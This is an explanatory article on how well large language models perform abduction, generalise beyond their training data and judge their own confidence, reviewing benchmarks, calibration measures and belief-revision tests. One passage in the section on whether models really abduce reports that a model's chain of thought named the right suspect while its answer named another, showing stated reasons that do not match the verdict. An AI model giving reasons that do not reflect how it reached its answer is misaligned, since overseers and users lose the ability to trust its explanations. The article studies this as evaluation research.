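# Limits of large language models in abduction, out-of-distribution generalisation and self-knowledge

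## What do abduction, out-of-distribution generalisation and self-knowledge mean?

A large language model (LLM), such as one of OpenAI's GPT models or Anthropic's Claude, is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, drawing each piece from probabilities it learned from an enormous body of writing. LLMs do well on many problems whose answer follows from the information in the question, but the evidence is weaker or mixed for three other abilities. Abduction is inferring a hypothesis because it would explain an observation. Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation is success on tasks that differ in kind, and not only in detail, from those in a model's training data. Self-knowledge in an LLM is the ability to judge what it knows and can do. The term does not imply consciousness, and researchers measure self-knowledge mostly by comparing a model's confidence with its results.

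### Three kinds of inference

*What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (Floridi, Morley and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a wet lawn to distinguish abduction from deduction and induction. The rule is that overnight rain leaves the lawn wet, the case is that it rained last night, and the result is that the lawn is wet this morning. Deduction infers the result from the rule and the case. If both premises are true, the lawn must be wet. Induction infers the rule from cases and results, as when someone sees a wet lawn after each of thirty rainy nights and concludes that rain always wets the lawn. Abduction infers the case from the rule and the result. The lawn is wet and rain would explain it, so perhaps it rained.

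If a lawn is wet, it may have rained, but a sprinkler would explain it too. If the street turns out to be dry, most of the reason for believing in rain is gone, even though the lawn is still wet. An extra premise can weaken an inductive or abductive inference in this way, but not a valid deduction. Induction and abduction are also both "ampliative", meaning that their conclusions go beyond what the premises contain.

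In Igor Douven's *Abduction* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2011, revised 2025), an abductive inference appeals to how well something would explain the evidence, while an inductive one appeals only to observed frequencies. The distinction is not sharp. Someone who has seen many grey elephants and no others may conclude that all elephants are grey because that would best explain why all the ones they saw were grey. This counts as abduction even though the evidence is a count of observed cases.

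Research on language models also blurs the line between abduction and induction. *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of abduction in LLMs, lists Mini-ARC as a test of abduction. In Mini-ARC, the solver looks at small coloured grids and works out the rule that turns one into another, which is induction by the definitions above. Both labels are defensible, but a score for "abduction" means little without knowing the task.

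### From Peirce's schema to a two-stage definition

Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914), the American philosopher who coined the term, gave abduction a logical form, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* sets out. In paraphrase:

1. Someone observes a surprising fact, C.
2. If A were true, C would be no surprise.
3. So there is some reason to suspect that A is true.

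Wet grass gives only a reason to suspect rain, and Peirce left it to later tests to show whether the suspicion was right. He also held that abduction is the only form of inference that introduces new ideas. Harry Frankfurt objected in 1958 that the hypothesis A already appears in the second line of the schema. Whoever reasons this way must have thought of rain before the inference starts, so the schema cannot have produced the idea.

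In a 1965 paper, Gilbert Harman shifted attention to a later step, "inference to the best explanation", in which one infers that a hypothesis is true because it would explain the evidence better than any rival would. He thought this inference was warranted only once the reasoner could reject the rivals. His grounds for preferring one explanation were simplicity, plausibility, how much it explains and freedom from ad hoc additions, but he defined none of these. *Harman and Inference to the Best Explanation*, a chapter in a Cambridge University Press book, cautions that Harman set a standard for justified inference and that working scientists do not always proceed that way. For example, an experimenter may plan a control to exclude a rival hypothesis only after hearing of it from a colleague.

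In *Inference to the Best Explanation*, the philosopher Peter Lipton (2000) made two needed repairs to Harman's formula. First, he added that the best explanation must also be good enough, because the best one available may still be poor. A scientist can therefore accept none of the candidates. Second, he distinguished two senses of "best": an explanation can be likely, or it can be "lovely", meaning that it would provide a great deal of understanding if true. "Opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power" is very likely but explains almost nothing. Lipton claimed that people use loveliness as a guide to likeliness. If he is right, readers rely on the same guide when a machine gives them a fluent and satisfying explanation, and that guide can mislead them.

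Current work on LLMs mostly fits a two-stage definition of abduction that Salimi and colleagues draw from Lipton's later writing. The first stage, hypothesis generation, means producing candidate explanations without being given any. For the wet lawn, these might be rain, a sprinkler, heavy dew or a burst pipe. Generation ranges from recalling a familiar pattern to inventing something new. The second stage, hypothesis selection, means choosing the best explanation from a supplied list. Deduction often helps with selection. For example, rain would also have wet the street, so one can check the street.

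The stages can fail separately. If the list holds only rain and a sprinkler, and the real cause is a burst pipe, then flawless selection still gives a wrong answer. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen called this believing "the best of a bad lot". A multiple-choice test supplies the possible explanations, so it measures selection but not generation. Published findings conflict on whether models are better or worse at abduction than at deduction, and Salimi and colleagues attribute part of this to researchers testing different things under the same name.

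### How a language model learns

Training usually begins with next-token prediction. A token is a word or part of a word. The model reads a stretch of text, assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that really came next becomes more probable. Repeated over billions of words, this produces a model that can score or generate whole passages, because the probability of a passage y following a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

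$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here T is the number of tokens in the passage, and each factor is the probability of one token given the prompt and all the tokens before it.

Developers then train the model further, usually with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and is rewarded for some of them, which makes similar answers more likely. The reward can come from human preferences. For mathematics and programming, it often comes from an automatic check against a known answer or a set of tests. Training with automatic checks has produced reasoning models, which write a long intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

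*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes one common version of the procedure. The model attempts the same question several times, and each attempt gets a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The algorithm calculates each attempt's weight by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If two attempts out of eight succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets a weight of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. If all eight fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, so the method can only strengthen what the model already manages some of the time.

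Floridi and colleagues argue that LLMs do not abduce at all, because token prediction only reproduces the patterns of human explanations in the training text, which makes the output look like inference. They grant that models often choose the best explanation from a list at close to human level. The dispute is partly about what "abduction" means. Tests can measure how well a model produces and chooses explanations, but if abduction also requires grasping meaning and checking ideas against the world, no test score could establish it. Their argument also fits the first stage of training better than the second, where the model is rewarded for being right, however common or rare the wording, although an automatic check of the final answer does not cover the explanation that led to it.

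### Outside which distribution?

A model's training distribution is the range of texts and tasks from which its training examples came. A task can be new and still fall within that range. For example, multiplying two long numbers that nobody has ever multiplied together is still an ordinary multiplication problem. A task is out-of-distribution only if nothing of its kind was in the training data, so calling it that requires knowing what the data contained.

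Outsiders do not know what most leading models were trained on, because the companies keep the training texts and reinforcement learning tasks secret. When such a model solves a strange puzzle, it may have generalised, or it may have been trained on hundreds of similar puzzles. Searching the web for similar puzzles cannot rule out the second explanation, since a company can commission problems from experts or generate them with another model, and never publish them. Failure does not show that a puzzle was out of distribution either, because models also fail at tasks that their training covered.

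With full access to the data, researchers would still have to decide how different two tasks must be to count as different in kind, and there is no agreed measure of that.

Researchers therefore often use the term in a narrower sense, to mean outside the data used in a particular round of training. Wang and colleagues trained models on mathematics questions and called their tests of general reasoning out-of-distribution. The label is fair relative to that training, but their main model, Qwen3-8B, had already been trained extensively, and that earlier training may have included general reasoning problems. It is sensible to ask which distribution the task lies outside when interpreting any OOD result.

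Researchers can partly get around secrecy about training data in three ways. They can train a small model from scratch on data they control, but that model will be much weaker than the systems people use. They can write new problems and keep them private, which rules out memorised answers but not training on the same kind of problem. Or they can alter a task that a model is known to do well and test whether it still succeeds. This last method shows how far a skill extends, but the altered version may also have been in the training data.

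### Confidence and how to score it

Confidence is easier to measure, but we must first define it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, distinguish the probabilities a model assigns to its tokens, the confidence it states in words ("I am 80% sure") and behaviour such as hedging or refusing. These signals can disagree within one model, and users normally see only the last two. A model can rate its confidence in an answer it has already given, or estimate its chance of success before it tries, which is called in-advance confidence. It can also act on its confidence by abstaining, which means declining to answer because the answer is unknown or the question cannot be answered.

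Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. Of all the answers a calibrated model gives at 70% confidence, 70% are correct. The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE):

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

To calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), we sort N answers into M bins by stated confidence. For each bin B_m, we take the gap between the share of right answers, acc, and the average confidence, conf. The ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin, so it is zero when the average confidence in every bin equals the share of right answers.

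Suppose model A answers 100 questions, states 90% confidence every time and gets 60 right. All its answers fall in one bin, and the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30, so model A is overconfident by 30 percentage points.

Model B also gets 60 right and states 60% confidence every time, so its calibration error is zero. But its confidence is useless for finding mistakes, because it is the same for the 40 wrong answers as for the 60 right ones. B lacks discrimination, the tendency to give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. The common measure of discrimination is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A and B both score 0.5, because all 60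 × 40 = 2,400 pairs of right and wrong answers in each model are ties.

A third model, C, shows the reverse fault. It states 90% on its 60 right answers and 80% on its 40 wrong ones.

| Model | Stated confidence | Right out of 100 | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% on every answer | 60 | 0.30 | 0.5 |
| B | 60% on every answer | 60 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | 90% when right, 80% when wrong | 60 | 0.38 | 1 |

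C has the worst calibration of the three but perfect discrimination, so a user who discards its 80% answers will never accept a mistake. Its ECE also depends on the binning, and drops from 0.38 to 0.26 if the 80% and 90% answers are put into one wide bin. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn about this sensitivity and note that researchers rarely justify their choice of bins.

Researchers disagree about which measure deserves more weight. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) relies on AUROC because the percentages models report are often on the wrong scale even when their order is informative. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider a ranking less useful in deployment than confidence figures that match actual accuracy. Which measure is more useful depends largely on who is using the figures. A company with thousands of checked answers from model C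 can work out how often the model is right when it reports 80% confidence, but a person who asks it a single question cannot. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also looked through the public reports for nine model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figures. They offer this as an illustration, not a full survey.

### Why examine the three together?

A model needs all three abilities to check work, whether its own or another's, and it can let an error through even if it is strong in two of them. Suppose that a program passes all its tests but produces accounts that are a few pence out. The model has to come up with the idea that the program rounds too early, without a list of possible faults to choose from. This is hypothesis generation. If its training never covered programs of this kind, it also has to apply what it learned from familiar ones. Someone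 then has to use the model's verdict to decide whether to release the program or look again. A verdict of "no fault found" is little use for that decision unless the model is less confident in the cases where it has missed something.

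## How well do models choose and produce explanations?

LLMs' performance on abduction can be compared with their performance on deduction and induction. A survey by Salimi and colleagues pooled published results from three 2025 studies and found a median accuracy of 79.96% for deduction, 42.5% for abduction and 28.8% for induction. These figures suggest that models are about half as accurate at abduction as at deduction, but the evidence is weaker than it looks.

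### Is abduction harder for models than deduction?

The medians are hard to compare because the three pools contain different kinds of question. The abduction pool includes α-NLI, where the model chooses between two explanations and guessing scores 50%. It also includes α-NLG, where the model writes an explanation and guessing would score almost nothing. Other items come from fact-checking and from puzzles with formal rules. A different mix would give a different median, even with the same models.

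The models are also old. They include Llama 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, and none of them is a reasoning model. Salimi and colleagues advise caution because few experiments have tested the same model in the same way on more than one kind of inference.

Abe, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models*, ran a better-matched comparison. They gave models pairs of sentences such as these:

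- All things that were in the bag are white.
- These balls are white.

In the abduction task, the model had to pick the hypothesis that would explain the second sentence. The right answer is that the balls were in the bag. In the deduction task, it had to pick what follows from the two sentences. The right answer here is "neither", because white balls could have come from somewhere else.

Changing the first sentence to "All white things were in the bag" swaps the answers. It now follows for certain that these balls were in the bag, but that does not explain why they are white. Every pair of sentences in the experiment has this property, so the right answer to one task is always wrong for the other.

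Abe and colleagues built 216 such pairs from 27 sets of terms and eight logical patterns. The options were always a hypothesis, its negation and "neither". They tested four models, first without worked examples and then with eight. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

| Model | Abduction, no examples | Deduction, no examples | Abduction, eight examples | Deduction, eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
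| GPT-3.5 | 31.0 | 33.8 | 29.6 | 46.3 |
| GPT-4 | 41.7 | 72.2 | 28.7 | 95.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 37.5 | 43.5 | 28.7 | 49.5 |
| Llama-3-70B | 37.0 | 53.2 | 75.5 | 84.7 |

The models scored higher on deduction than on abduction in all eight comparisons. The right answer to half the abduction problems is "neither", so always answering "neither" would score 50%. That is higher than every abduction result in the table except Llama-3-70B's with examples.

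Given no examples, GPT-4 never chose "neither" on the 108 abduction problems where it was the correct answer. In each of those problems, one of the other two options follows deductively, and GPT-4 often picked it. Its answers to the abduction task matched the answer key for deduction 51.9% of the time and the correct key only 41.7%. Some of its errors, then, come from confusing what explains a fact with what follows from it. The wording of the task does not seem to be the cause, since replacing "hypothesis" with "reason" made little difference.

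The models also showed belief bias, the human tendency to reason worse when the premises clash with common sense. GPT-4 solved 31 of the 66 abduction problems whose rule agreed with common sense, such as "all people that had a fun time are smiling". It solved 23 of the 66 whose rule did not, such as the rule that everything made in a sweet restaurant is spicy. The models showed the same bias in deduction, so it is not specific to abduction.

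This experiment is better evidence than the pooled medians, but it tested models from 2023 and 2024. Abe and colleagues also limited answers to ten tokens, which left no room for a chain of thought. A current reasoning model might well distinguish the two questions. No people took the test, so it cannot show whether the models did worse than people would.

### Choosing an explanation and writing one

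*AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test of newer models. It brings 27 existing datasets from ten fields, including medicine, cybersecurity and detective stories, into one framework. The researchers tested eight LLMs on 50 questions from each dataset. Four are larger models accessed over the internet: Qwen-3.5-27B, Gemma-4-31B, GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.8-Flash. The other four are small Gemma and Qwen models that the researchers ran themselves. The results below come from the 21 datasets in which the model has all the evidence from the start. In the other six, it must ask for evidence or receives it in stages, and scores are generally lower.

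ART, one of the 21, consists of very short stories with the middle missing. In one item, the narrator's wife has Martin Luther King Day off, and the couple then spend a relaxing evening on the couch. The model must choose what happened in between:

1. They spent the day cycling at the lake.
2. They did not have time to do anything.

The first option is better. A day's cycling would explain the evening on the couch, while having no time fits badly with a day off.

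In the other version of ART, the model is given only the beginning and the end and has to write the middle. The average score falls from 84.5% for choosing the middle to 38.2% for writing it. On e-CARE, where the choice is between two possible causes of an event, the average falls from 82.8% to 47.5%. These averages cover all the models, including the small ones.

The large gap between hypothesis selection and hypothesis generation may partly reflect how the two versions are marked. When the model chooses an explanation, a program checks the option number, but when it writes one, an LLM judge (a language model that grades another model's answers) compares it with a single reference. The judge's instructions are to give 1 if the answer identifies the same explanation as the reference and 0 otherwise. If a model writes that the couple had spent the day digging their garden, the judge should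 give it 0, even though this explains the evening as well as cycling does.

The survey by Salimi and colleagues shows how much the results depend on the way explanations are marked. They asked a judge only whether each written explanation validly linked the two observations. By that standard, 94.0% of the explanations GPT-5.4 wrote for ART passed, while it chose the right option in 87.2% of the items. With this judge, writing an explanation looks slightly easier than choosing one.

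The e-CARE figure is also higher for writing (93.6%) than for choosing (88.0%). However, the survey's writing task for e-CARE is a different problem from picking a cause, because it gives the model both the cause and the effect and asks for the general principle that connects them.

Neither kind of judge conclusively shows how well models produce explanations, because the strict one rejects good explanations that differ from the reference and the lenient one accepts any coherent explanation, however unlikely. The two projects also used different models and prompts. Salimi and colleagues checked random samples of the AbductionBench judge's verdicts by hand, but did not systematically measure how often the judge was right.

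The best evidence for a real gap between choosing and producing explanations comes from DDXPlus, a collection of patient cases. Each case has one main diagnosis, and the survey used the same measure with and without a list of candidate diagnoses. With the list, GPT-5.4 ranked the right diagnosis first in 79.75% of 400 cases and in its top three in 98.7%. Without it, GPT-5.4 had to name three diagnoses itself, and it included the right one in 63.0% of 200 cases. All eleven models in the survey scored between 36 and 48 percentage points lower on the top-three measure without the list.

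Some of that loss is again due to the format. The judge rejected any disease name that was broader or narrower than the reference, even if a doctor would have thought it close enough. Three picks from a list will also sometimes include the right answer by luck, and more often if the list is short. Still, the loss is large and appears in every model, so models probably recognise the right explanation more easily than they come up with it.

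### Rejecting a bad explanation

Lipton added to Harman's formula the requirement that the best explanation also be good. A model can choose correctly between two options without judging this, because it only has to compare them. Salimi and colleagues came closer to testing this judgement in AbductionBench by rerunning the selection datasets and allowing more than one answer. Every model's accuracy fell, by 10.6 points on average. It fell by about 4 points for Qwen-3.5-27B and 28 for Qwen-3.5-2B, the smallest of the family.

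These questions require a model to judge each explanation separately, and smaller models seem to be much worse at that. The marking is also stricter, since the model must pick exactly the right set. GPT-4's failure to answer "neither" in the syllogism experiment may be related, though that experiment always included a valid deduction that could mislead it.

### How do models compare with people?

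The survey gives human averages for four selection tests. The table sets them beside GPT-5.4's scores, in per cent.

| Test | What the solver chooses | People | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ART | The missing middle of a very short story | 91.4 | 87.2 |
| e-CARE | The cause of an event | 92.0 | 88.0 |
| True Detective | The solution of a long mystery story | 47.0 | 42.9 |
| MuSR (murder cases) | The killer in a short mystery | 92.1 | 60.8 |

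GPT-5.4 scored below the human average on all four. It was far behind on MuSR, where the older GPT-4o did better, at 68.0%. The survey's prompts asked only for the number of the chosen option, so the models had little opportunity to work through the clues in writing. The result is a fair measure of quick answers but probably understates what GPT-5.4 could do with a chain of thought.

AbductionBench reports newer results that supersede two of these comparisons. Gemini-3.8-Flash scored 94.0% on ART and 73.3% on True Detective, where humans average 47% and the best solvers exceed 80%. Each dataset had only 50 questions, so one question is worth two percentage points and the ART result is no more than a tie with people. The lead over the human average on True Detective is too large to be explained by sampling luck alone.

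It may have other causes. At least one of the AbductionBench prompts for these mysteries included a warning that the obvious reading is usually wrong, which the survey's prompt did not. The stories have also been public since 2023, so newer models' training data may include some of them, with their solutions.

In one of the mysteries, a department store salesman sees a customer called Louis go back into his changing cubicle at 10:36. At 11:10 he finds Louis there, stabbed to death. Of the four suspects, Ed Puckett had already left the fitting room, Gene Roberts never tried anything on, and George Whitley was at the till from 10:50 until after 11:00. The intended answer is Justin Tanner, who took a sweater into the fitting room at 10:45 and left the department at 11:04 without buying it. The solver must find a few times in several hundred words about store activity and use them to eliminate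 the other three suspects.

GPT-5.6-Luna got this case wrong. It described Tanner as a likely suspect in its chain of thought, but then answered Ed Puckett.

Long cases like this also separate LLMs from a much simpler kind of system. Jev, a commercial product from TypeSafe AI, takes a question with fixed options and returns a choice with probabilities, but writes no text. It scored 86.7% on ART and 88.0% on e-CARE, close to the best LLMs, but only 36.0% on True Detective. TypeSafe AI has not published how Jev works. Its results suggest that choosing between two short explanations is much easier than combining many clues, and that high scores on ART and e-CARE are not very impressive.

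The survey also compares GPT-5.4's explanations with ones written by people, using an LLM as the judge. On ART, the judge preferred GPT-5.4's explanation to the human reference in 71.3% of cases. On UNcommonsense, a dataset of everyday situations with unlikely outcomes, it preferred GPT-5.4's explanations to those of paid crowd workers in 84.0% of cases.

The judge's instructions for UNcommonsense were not to reward length, polish or an AI-like style, but it may not have followed them. When Salimi and colleagues instead measured similarity to the human wording, GPT-4o came first on ART and DeepSeek-V3.2 came first on UNcommonsense. These results show that GPT-5.4 writes explanations that another model judges convincing, but as Lipton's distinction between likely and lovely explanations implies, a convincing explanation need not be true.

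All these comparisons leave out the strongest current systems. The eight models in AbductionBench include no Claude model and no flagship such as GPT-6 Astra. Half of them are small, which lowers the averages. Salimi and colleagues also dropped datasets that current models had already mastered, which lowers the averages further. The 38.2% on ART is therefore not good evidence of the limit of what LLMs can do.

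### When does writing out the reasoning help?

AbductionBench also compares asking for the answer alone with asking for a chain of thought first. The effect depends heavily on the task. NeuLR gives the model a set of facts and a target, and asks which one missing fact would make the target derivable. With a chain of thought, Gemma-4-E2B rose from 28.0% to 62.0% and Qwen-3.5-4B from 13.3% to 68.0%, which brought these small models level with the large ones. A model can solve such a problem by working backwards from the target one step at a time, and writing the steps down helps it keep track of them.

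Chain of thought often lowered scores on tasks with more room for invention. GPT-5.6-Luna's score fell from 76.7% to 64.7% on a dataset about mechanisms in materials science, and Qwen-3.5-2B's fell from 34.7% to 18.7% on UNcommonsense. Salimi and colleagues conclude that chain of thought helps when a model must derive an explanation by linking premises or findings, but often lowers performance when it must propose a hypothesis freely.

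Their own results don't consistently fit that pattern. ProofWriter, which also asks for missing facts in a formal system, is one of their examples of a task that benefits. Gemma-4-E2B did rise there from 15.3% to 52.7%, but the larger Gemma-4-E4B fell on the same questions from 39.3% to 17.3%. Gemma-4-E4B fell even further, from 40.0% to 2.7%, on a dataset called UniADILR-HGc. Salimi and colleagues list this dataset among the open-ended tasks, but it is a formal puzzle that they marked by exact match. Exact match counts an answer in slightly the wrong form as a failure, so some of the loss may be unrelated to the quality of the hypothesis.

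Two further problems affect the comparison. The Qwen models often failed to complete their chains of thought, and Salimi and colleagues scored only the completed ones, which may inflate those models' scores. Also, a model asked for only the answer can still reason before it replies without showing it.

Answers with longer chains were also less accurate. On short questions, GPT-5.6-Luna was right 78.5% of the time when its chain had two steps and 53.1% when it had eight. Hard questions produce both long chains and wrong answers, so this does not mean that cutting a chain short would improve the answer.

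### How many explanations do models find?

Two formal tests in the survey suggest a different weakness, in finding all the possible explanations. On AbductionRules, where the model must supply one missing fact that would make a statement provable, GPT-5.4 got 99.6% right. On the survey's version of ProofWriter, where it had to list every fact that would do so on its own, it gave the complete list in only 21.5% of cases, though it scored 61.6 on a measure that gives credit for partly correct lists. The ProofWriter problems may also be harder in other ways, so these two results alone don't establish that finding all the explanations is the difficulty.

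*HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly, with problems simple enough for a program to list every valid explanation in advance. In one of its three tasks, the model sees a grid from above and must propose the stacks of blocks that could have produced the view. Blocks cannot float, so a column is fully described by its height. With a height limit of three, each occupied square can hold one, two or three blocks, so a view with two occupied squares has 3 × 3 = 9 valid answers, and a view with four has 81.

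In the second task, the model is told which parts of a network change when one part is disturbed, and it proposes a diagram of causes. Suppose disturbing A changes B and C, and disturbing B changes C. A chain from A to B to C fits, and so does the same chain with an extra arrow directly from A to C. In the third task, the model proposes logical formulas that could relate the traits of two parents to a trait in their offspring.

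Each test then has four steps:

1. A program lists all the explanations that fit the observations. Call their number M.
2. The model makes N proposals, and in most experiments N equals M.
3. A program checks each proposal against the observations and against the earlier proposals.
4. The program calculates three scores. Validity is the share of proposals that fit the observations. Uniqueness is the share that do not repeat an earlier proposal. Recovery is the share of the M valid explanations that the model found at least once.

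Suppose there are nine valid answers and the model makes nine proposals. Eight are valid but include only three different answers, and the ninth is new but wrong. Validity is 8/9, or 89%. Uniqueness is 4/9, or 44%, because the wrong answer also counts as new. Recovery is 3/9, or 33%. An ordinary accuracy score would be 89%, which wouldn't show that the model had overlooked two thirds of the valid answers. Programs do all the checking, so this test also avoids the problems with LLM judges.

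Chen and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1. As the number of possible explanations grew, validity often stayed high, but uniqueness and recovery fell because the models kept giving the same few answers. Reasoning models generally recovered more than the others on the task with logical formulas, but they showed the same decline. The models also repeated a few answers on real genetic data, where more than 100 hypotheses fitted the observations. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may find more of the possible explanations.

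A short calculation shows why narrowing and high validity go together. If the model proposes explanation h with probability p(h), then N independent proposals all miss it with probability (1 − p(h))^N. The expected recovery is therefore:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{RR}] = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{h}\Bigl(1-(1-p(h))^{N}\Bigr)$$

Suppose a problem has 100 valid explanations and a model makes 100 proposals, all of them valid. If the model proposes one of the same five explanations 99% of the time, it will find at most about six different explanations on average. If it is equally likely to propose any of the 100, it will find about 63. Even this ideal model misses more than a third through chance repeats, so a recovery score well below 100% is not by itself a sign of narrowing. The calculation assumes that each proposal is independent of the earlier ones. In the tests, the model's earlier proposals are part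 of the input for the next one, which ought to help it avoid repeating itself.

Asking the same model again is therefore an inefficient way to look for overlooked explanations. If an explanation has a one-in-a-thousand chance of coming up, seeing it will take roughly a thousand attempts. Chen and colleagues found that a different sampling method, which they call stratified decoding, reduced the narrowing but did not remove it.

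### Do models prefer simpler explanations?

HypoSpace rewards variety, which is not always good. In the task with logical formulas, "x and y" means the same as "not (not x or not y)". The program merges formulas that differ only in simple ways, such as the order of their terms, but it would count these two as separate hypotheses wherever the size limit allows both. A model that gives only the shorter formula therefore scores lower on recovery, even though Harman's criteria, which include simplicity, give it a good reason to prefer that formula.

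The other tests don't show whether models favour simple explanations either. Marking against a reference rewards answers that match it, whether or not it is simple. The survey's judge for ART considered "minimality" but combined it with other qualities in a single verdict, which cannot show how much simplicity counted. A direct test would offer explanations that fit the evidence equally well and differ only in how much they assume.

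### Do models perform abduction or only appear to?

Floridi and colleagues think that LLMs reproduce the patterns of human explanations without making any inference. In their survey, Salimi and colleagues say it is unclear whether higher scores mean that models have learned to construct explanations or have only become better at picking likely answers, because most benchmarks check only the final answer.

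The selection scores partly support the sceptics. Jev does nearly as well as the best LLMs on ART and e-CARE without writing any explanation, so success on those tests cannot show that a system has constructed one. A written explanation does not prove that the model used it, either. GPT-5.6-Luna named the right suspect in the department store case and then accused someone else. In a MuSR case, Gemini-3.8-Flash made the opposite mistake, ending its chain of thought with doubts about one suspect's opportunity and then correctly naming the other. These are single cases, and the chain of thought may leave out whatever actually produced the answer, but they show that a model's stated reasons can fail to match its verdict.

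Results on formal puzzles are evidence that models do more than imitate familiar explanations. GPT-5.4 found the missing fact in 99.6% of the AbductionRules problems and 70.8% of the NeuLR problems. A familiar-sounding explanation would not be enough to solve these problems, because the answer depends on the particular facts supplied. But abduction is also closest to deduction here, since a solver can find the missing fact by working backwards through the rules. The results therefore leave room to doubt that models abduce when there are no rules to follow.

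For anyone who relies on a model's explanations, the disagreement matters less than it may seem. Both sides can accept that a model often picks the right explanation from a list. They can also accept that this doesn't guarantee that the model would have thought of the explanation unaided, or that the reasons it gives are the ones behind its choice.

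## Do models look for the right evidence and revise a wrong explanation?

Most of the tests so far gave the model all the evidence at once and asked for one answer. Doctors and engineers usually start with only a complaint or an alarm, form a first idea of the cause, and then choose a question or test whose result may change that idea. An investigator working this way can also fail by never asking for the evidence that points to the right explanation, or by keeping a wrong explanation after that evidence arrives.

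*MTDiag* (2026), a dataset of simulated consultations, illustrates the first failure with a patient who has had a headache for three weeks. The model playing the doctor assumes migraine or tension headache and asks only about stress, screen time, hydration and family history, none of which could have counted against that assumption. It diagnoses a tension headache and misses giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can cause blindness.

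A useful question is one that rival explanations would answer differently. Suppose the doctor puts tension headache at 80% and giant cell arteritis at 20%. If patients with either condition are equally likely to report stress, asking about stress changes nothing. Now suppose that half of the patients with arteritis have jaw pain when they chew, but only 1% of those with tension headaches do. A "yes" raises arteritis from 20% to about 93%, and a "no" lowers it to about 11%. The average value of a question q is its expected information gain:

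$$\mathrm{IG}(q) = H(D) - \sum_{a} p(a \mid q)\,H(D \mid q, a)$$

H(D) is the uncertainty about the diagnosis D, in bits, and the sum is the average uncertainty that remains after the answer a. Asking about stress gains nothing, and asking about the jaw gains about 0.23 bits. Some systems, such as BED-LLM (described in *LLM-as-an-Investigator*, 2026), choose their questions by estimating this gain. The models tested below have no such procedure built in.

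### Do models change their first answer?

In AbductionBench, Salimi and colleagues tested revision separately from questioning. They adapted AthenaBench, a set of cases in which the solver must name the group behind a series of cyberattacks. Each case has 15 to 25 items of evidence about the group's profile and motives, its techniques and its past incidents. The test runs as follows:

1. The model reads the first few items, usually four, and names one group.
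2. It reads the next few, with all the earlier evidence and its own earlier answers still in view, and names a group again.
3. This continues for four to six turns. The model cannot request evidence or stop early.
4. An LLM judge checks every answer, because many groups go by several names.

Eight models each worked through 50 cases, for a total of 400 episodes. In 78.5% of episodes, the model named the same group at every turn. In seven, it changed a wrong first answer to a right final one, and in two it did the reverse. Accuracy rose from 40% to 44% for Gemini-3.8-Flash and from 24% to 30% for GPT-5.6-Luna, and was the same at the start and end for the other six models. By these figures, about 326 first answers were wrong, and the models corrected only 2% of them.

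Salimi and colleagues conclude that models anchor, meaning they hold on to the explanation they formed from the first evidence. But a model with little knowledge of the right group cannot switch to it, however much evidence it is given. Comparing these results with results from models given the whole case at once would help to separate anchoring from lack of knowledge, but AbductionBench does not include that comparison for these cases. The 78.5% also includes episodes in which the first answer was right and needed no revision. *DERELAB* (2026), another test of belief revision, avoids that problem by measuring anchoring only where the correct answer changes along the way.

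The conditions were also unfavourable. Salimi and colleagues tested eight models, none of them a flagship. They switched off the models' built-in reasoning, or set it to the minimum for Gemini-3.8-Flash, and ran each episode once.

Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, found that models revised their answers far more. They split 1,035 exam-style medical cases into pieces and showed them to 11 models one piece at a time. In one condition, the model saw the question and answer options first and was told to wait until it had enough information, but it could change its answer later. In the other, the question came only at the end. The table gives results, as percentages, for four of the models on the largest set of cases.

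| Model | Whole case at once | First answer | Final answer | Question at the end | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.1 | 87.7 | 93.2 | 91.2 | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 95.5 | 76.5 | 94.8 | 95.0 | 20.0 | 1.7 |
| o4-mini | 95.3 | 76.3 | 93.6 | 94.8 | 18.9 | 1.7 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 67.9 | 31.8 | 32.4 | 57.0 | 2.1 | 1.6 |

GPT-5-mini corrected about 85% of its wrong first answers. It had two advantages over the models in the cyberattack task: the right answer was always among the options, and it had the medical knowledge to recognise it. MedGemma-1.5-4B, a small medical model, is a much clearer case of anchoring. It solved 67.9% of the cases when it saw all the information at once, but its final accuracy was 32.4% after it had answered early. Anchoring therefore occurs in some LLMs but not all.

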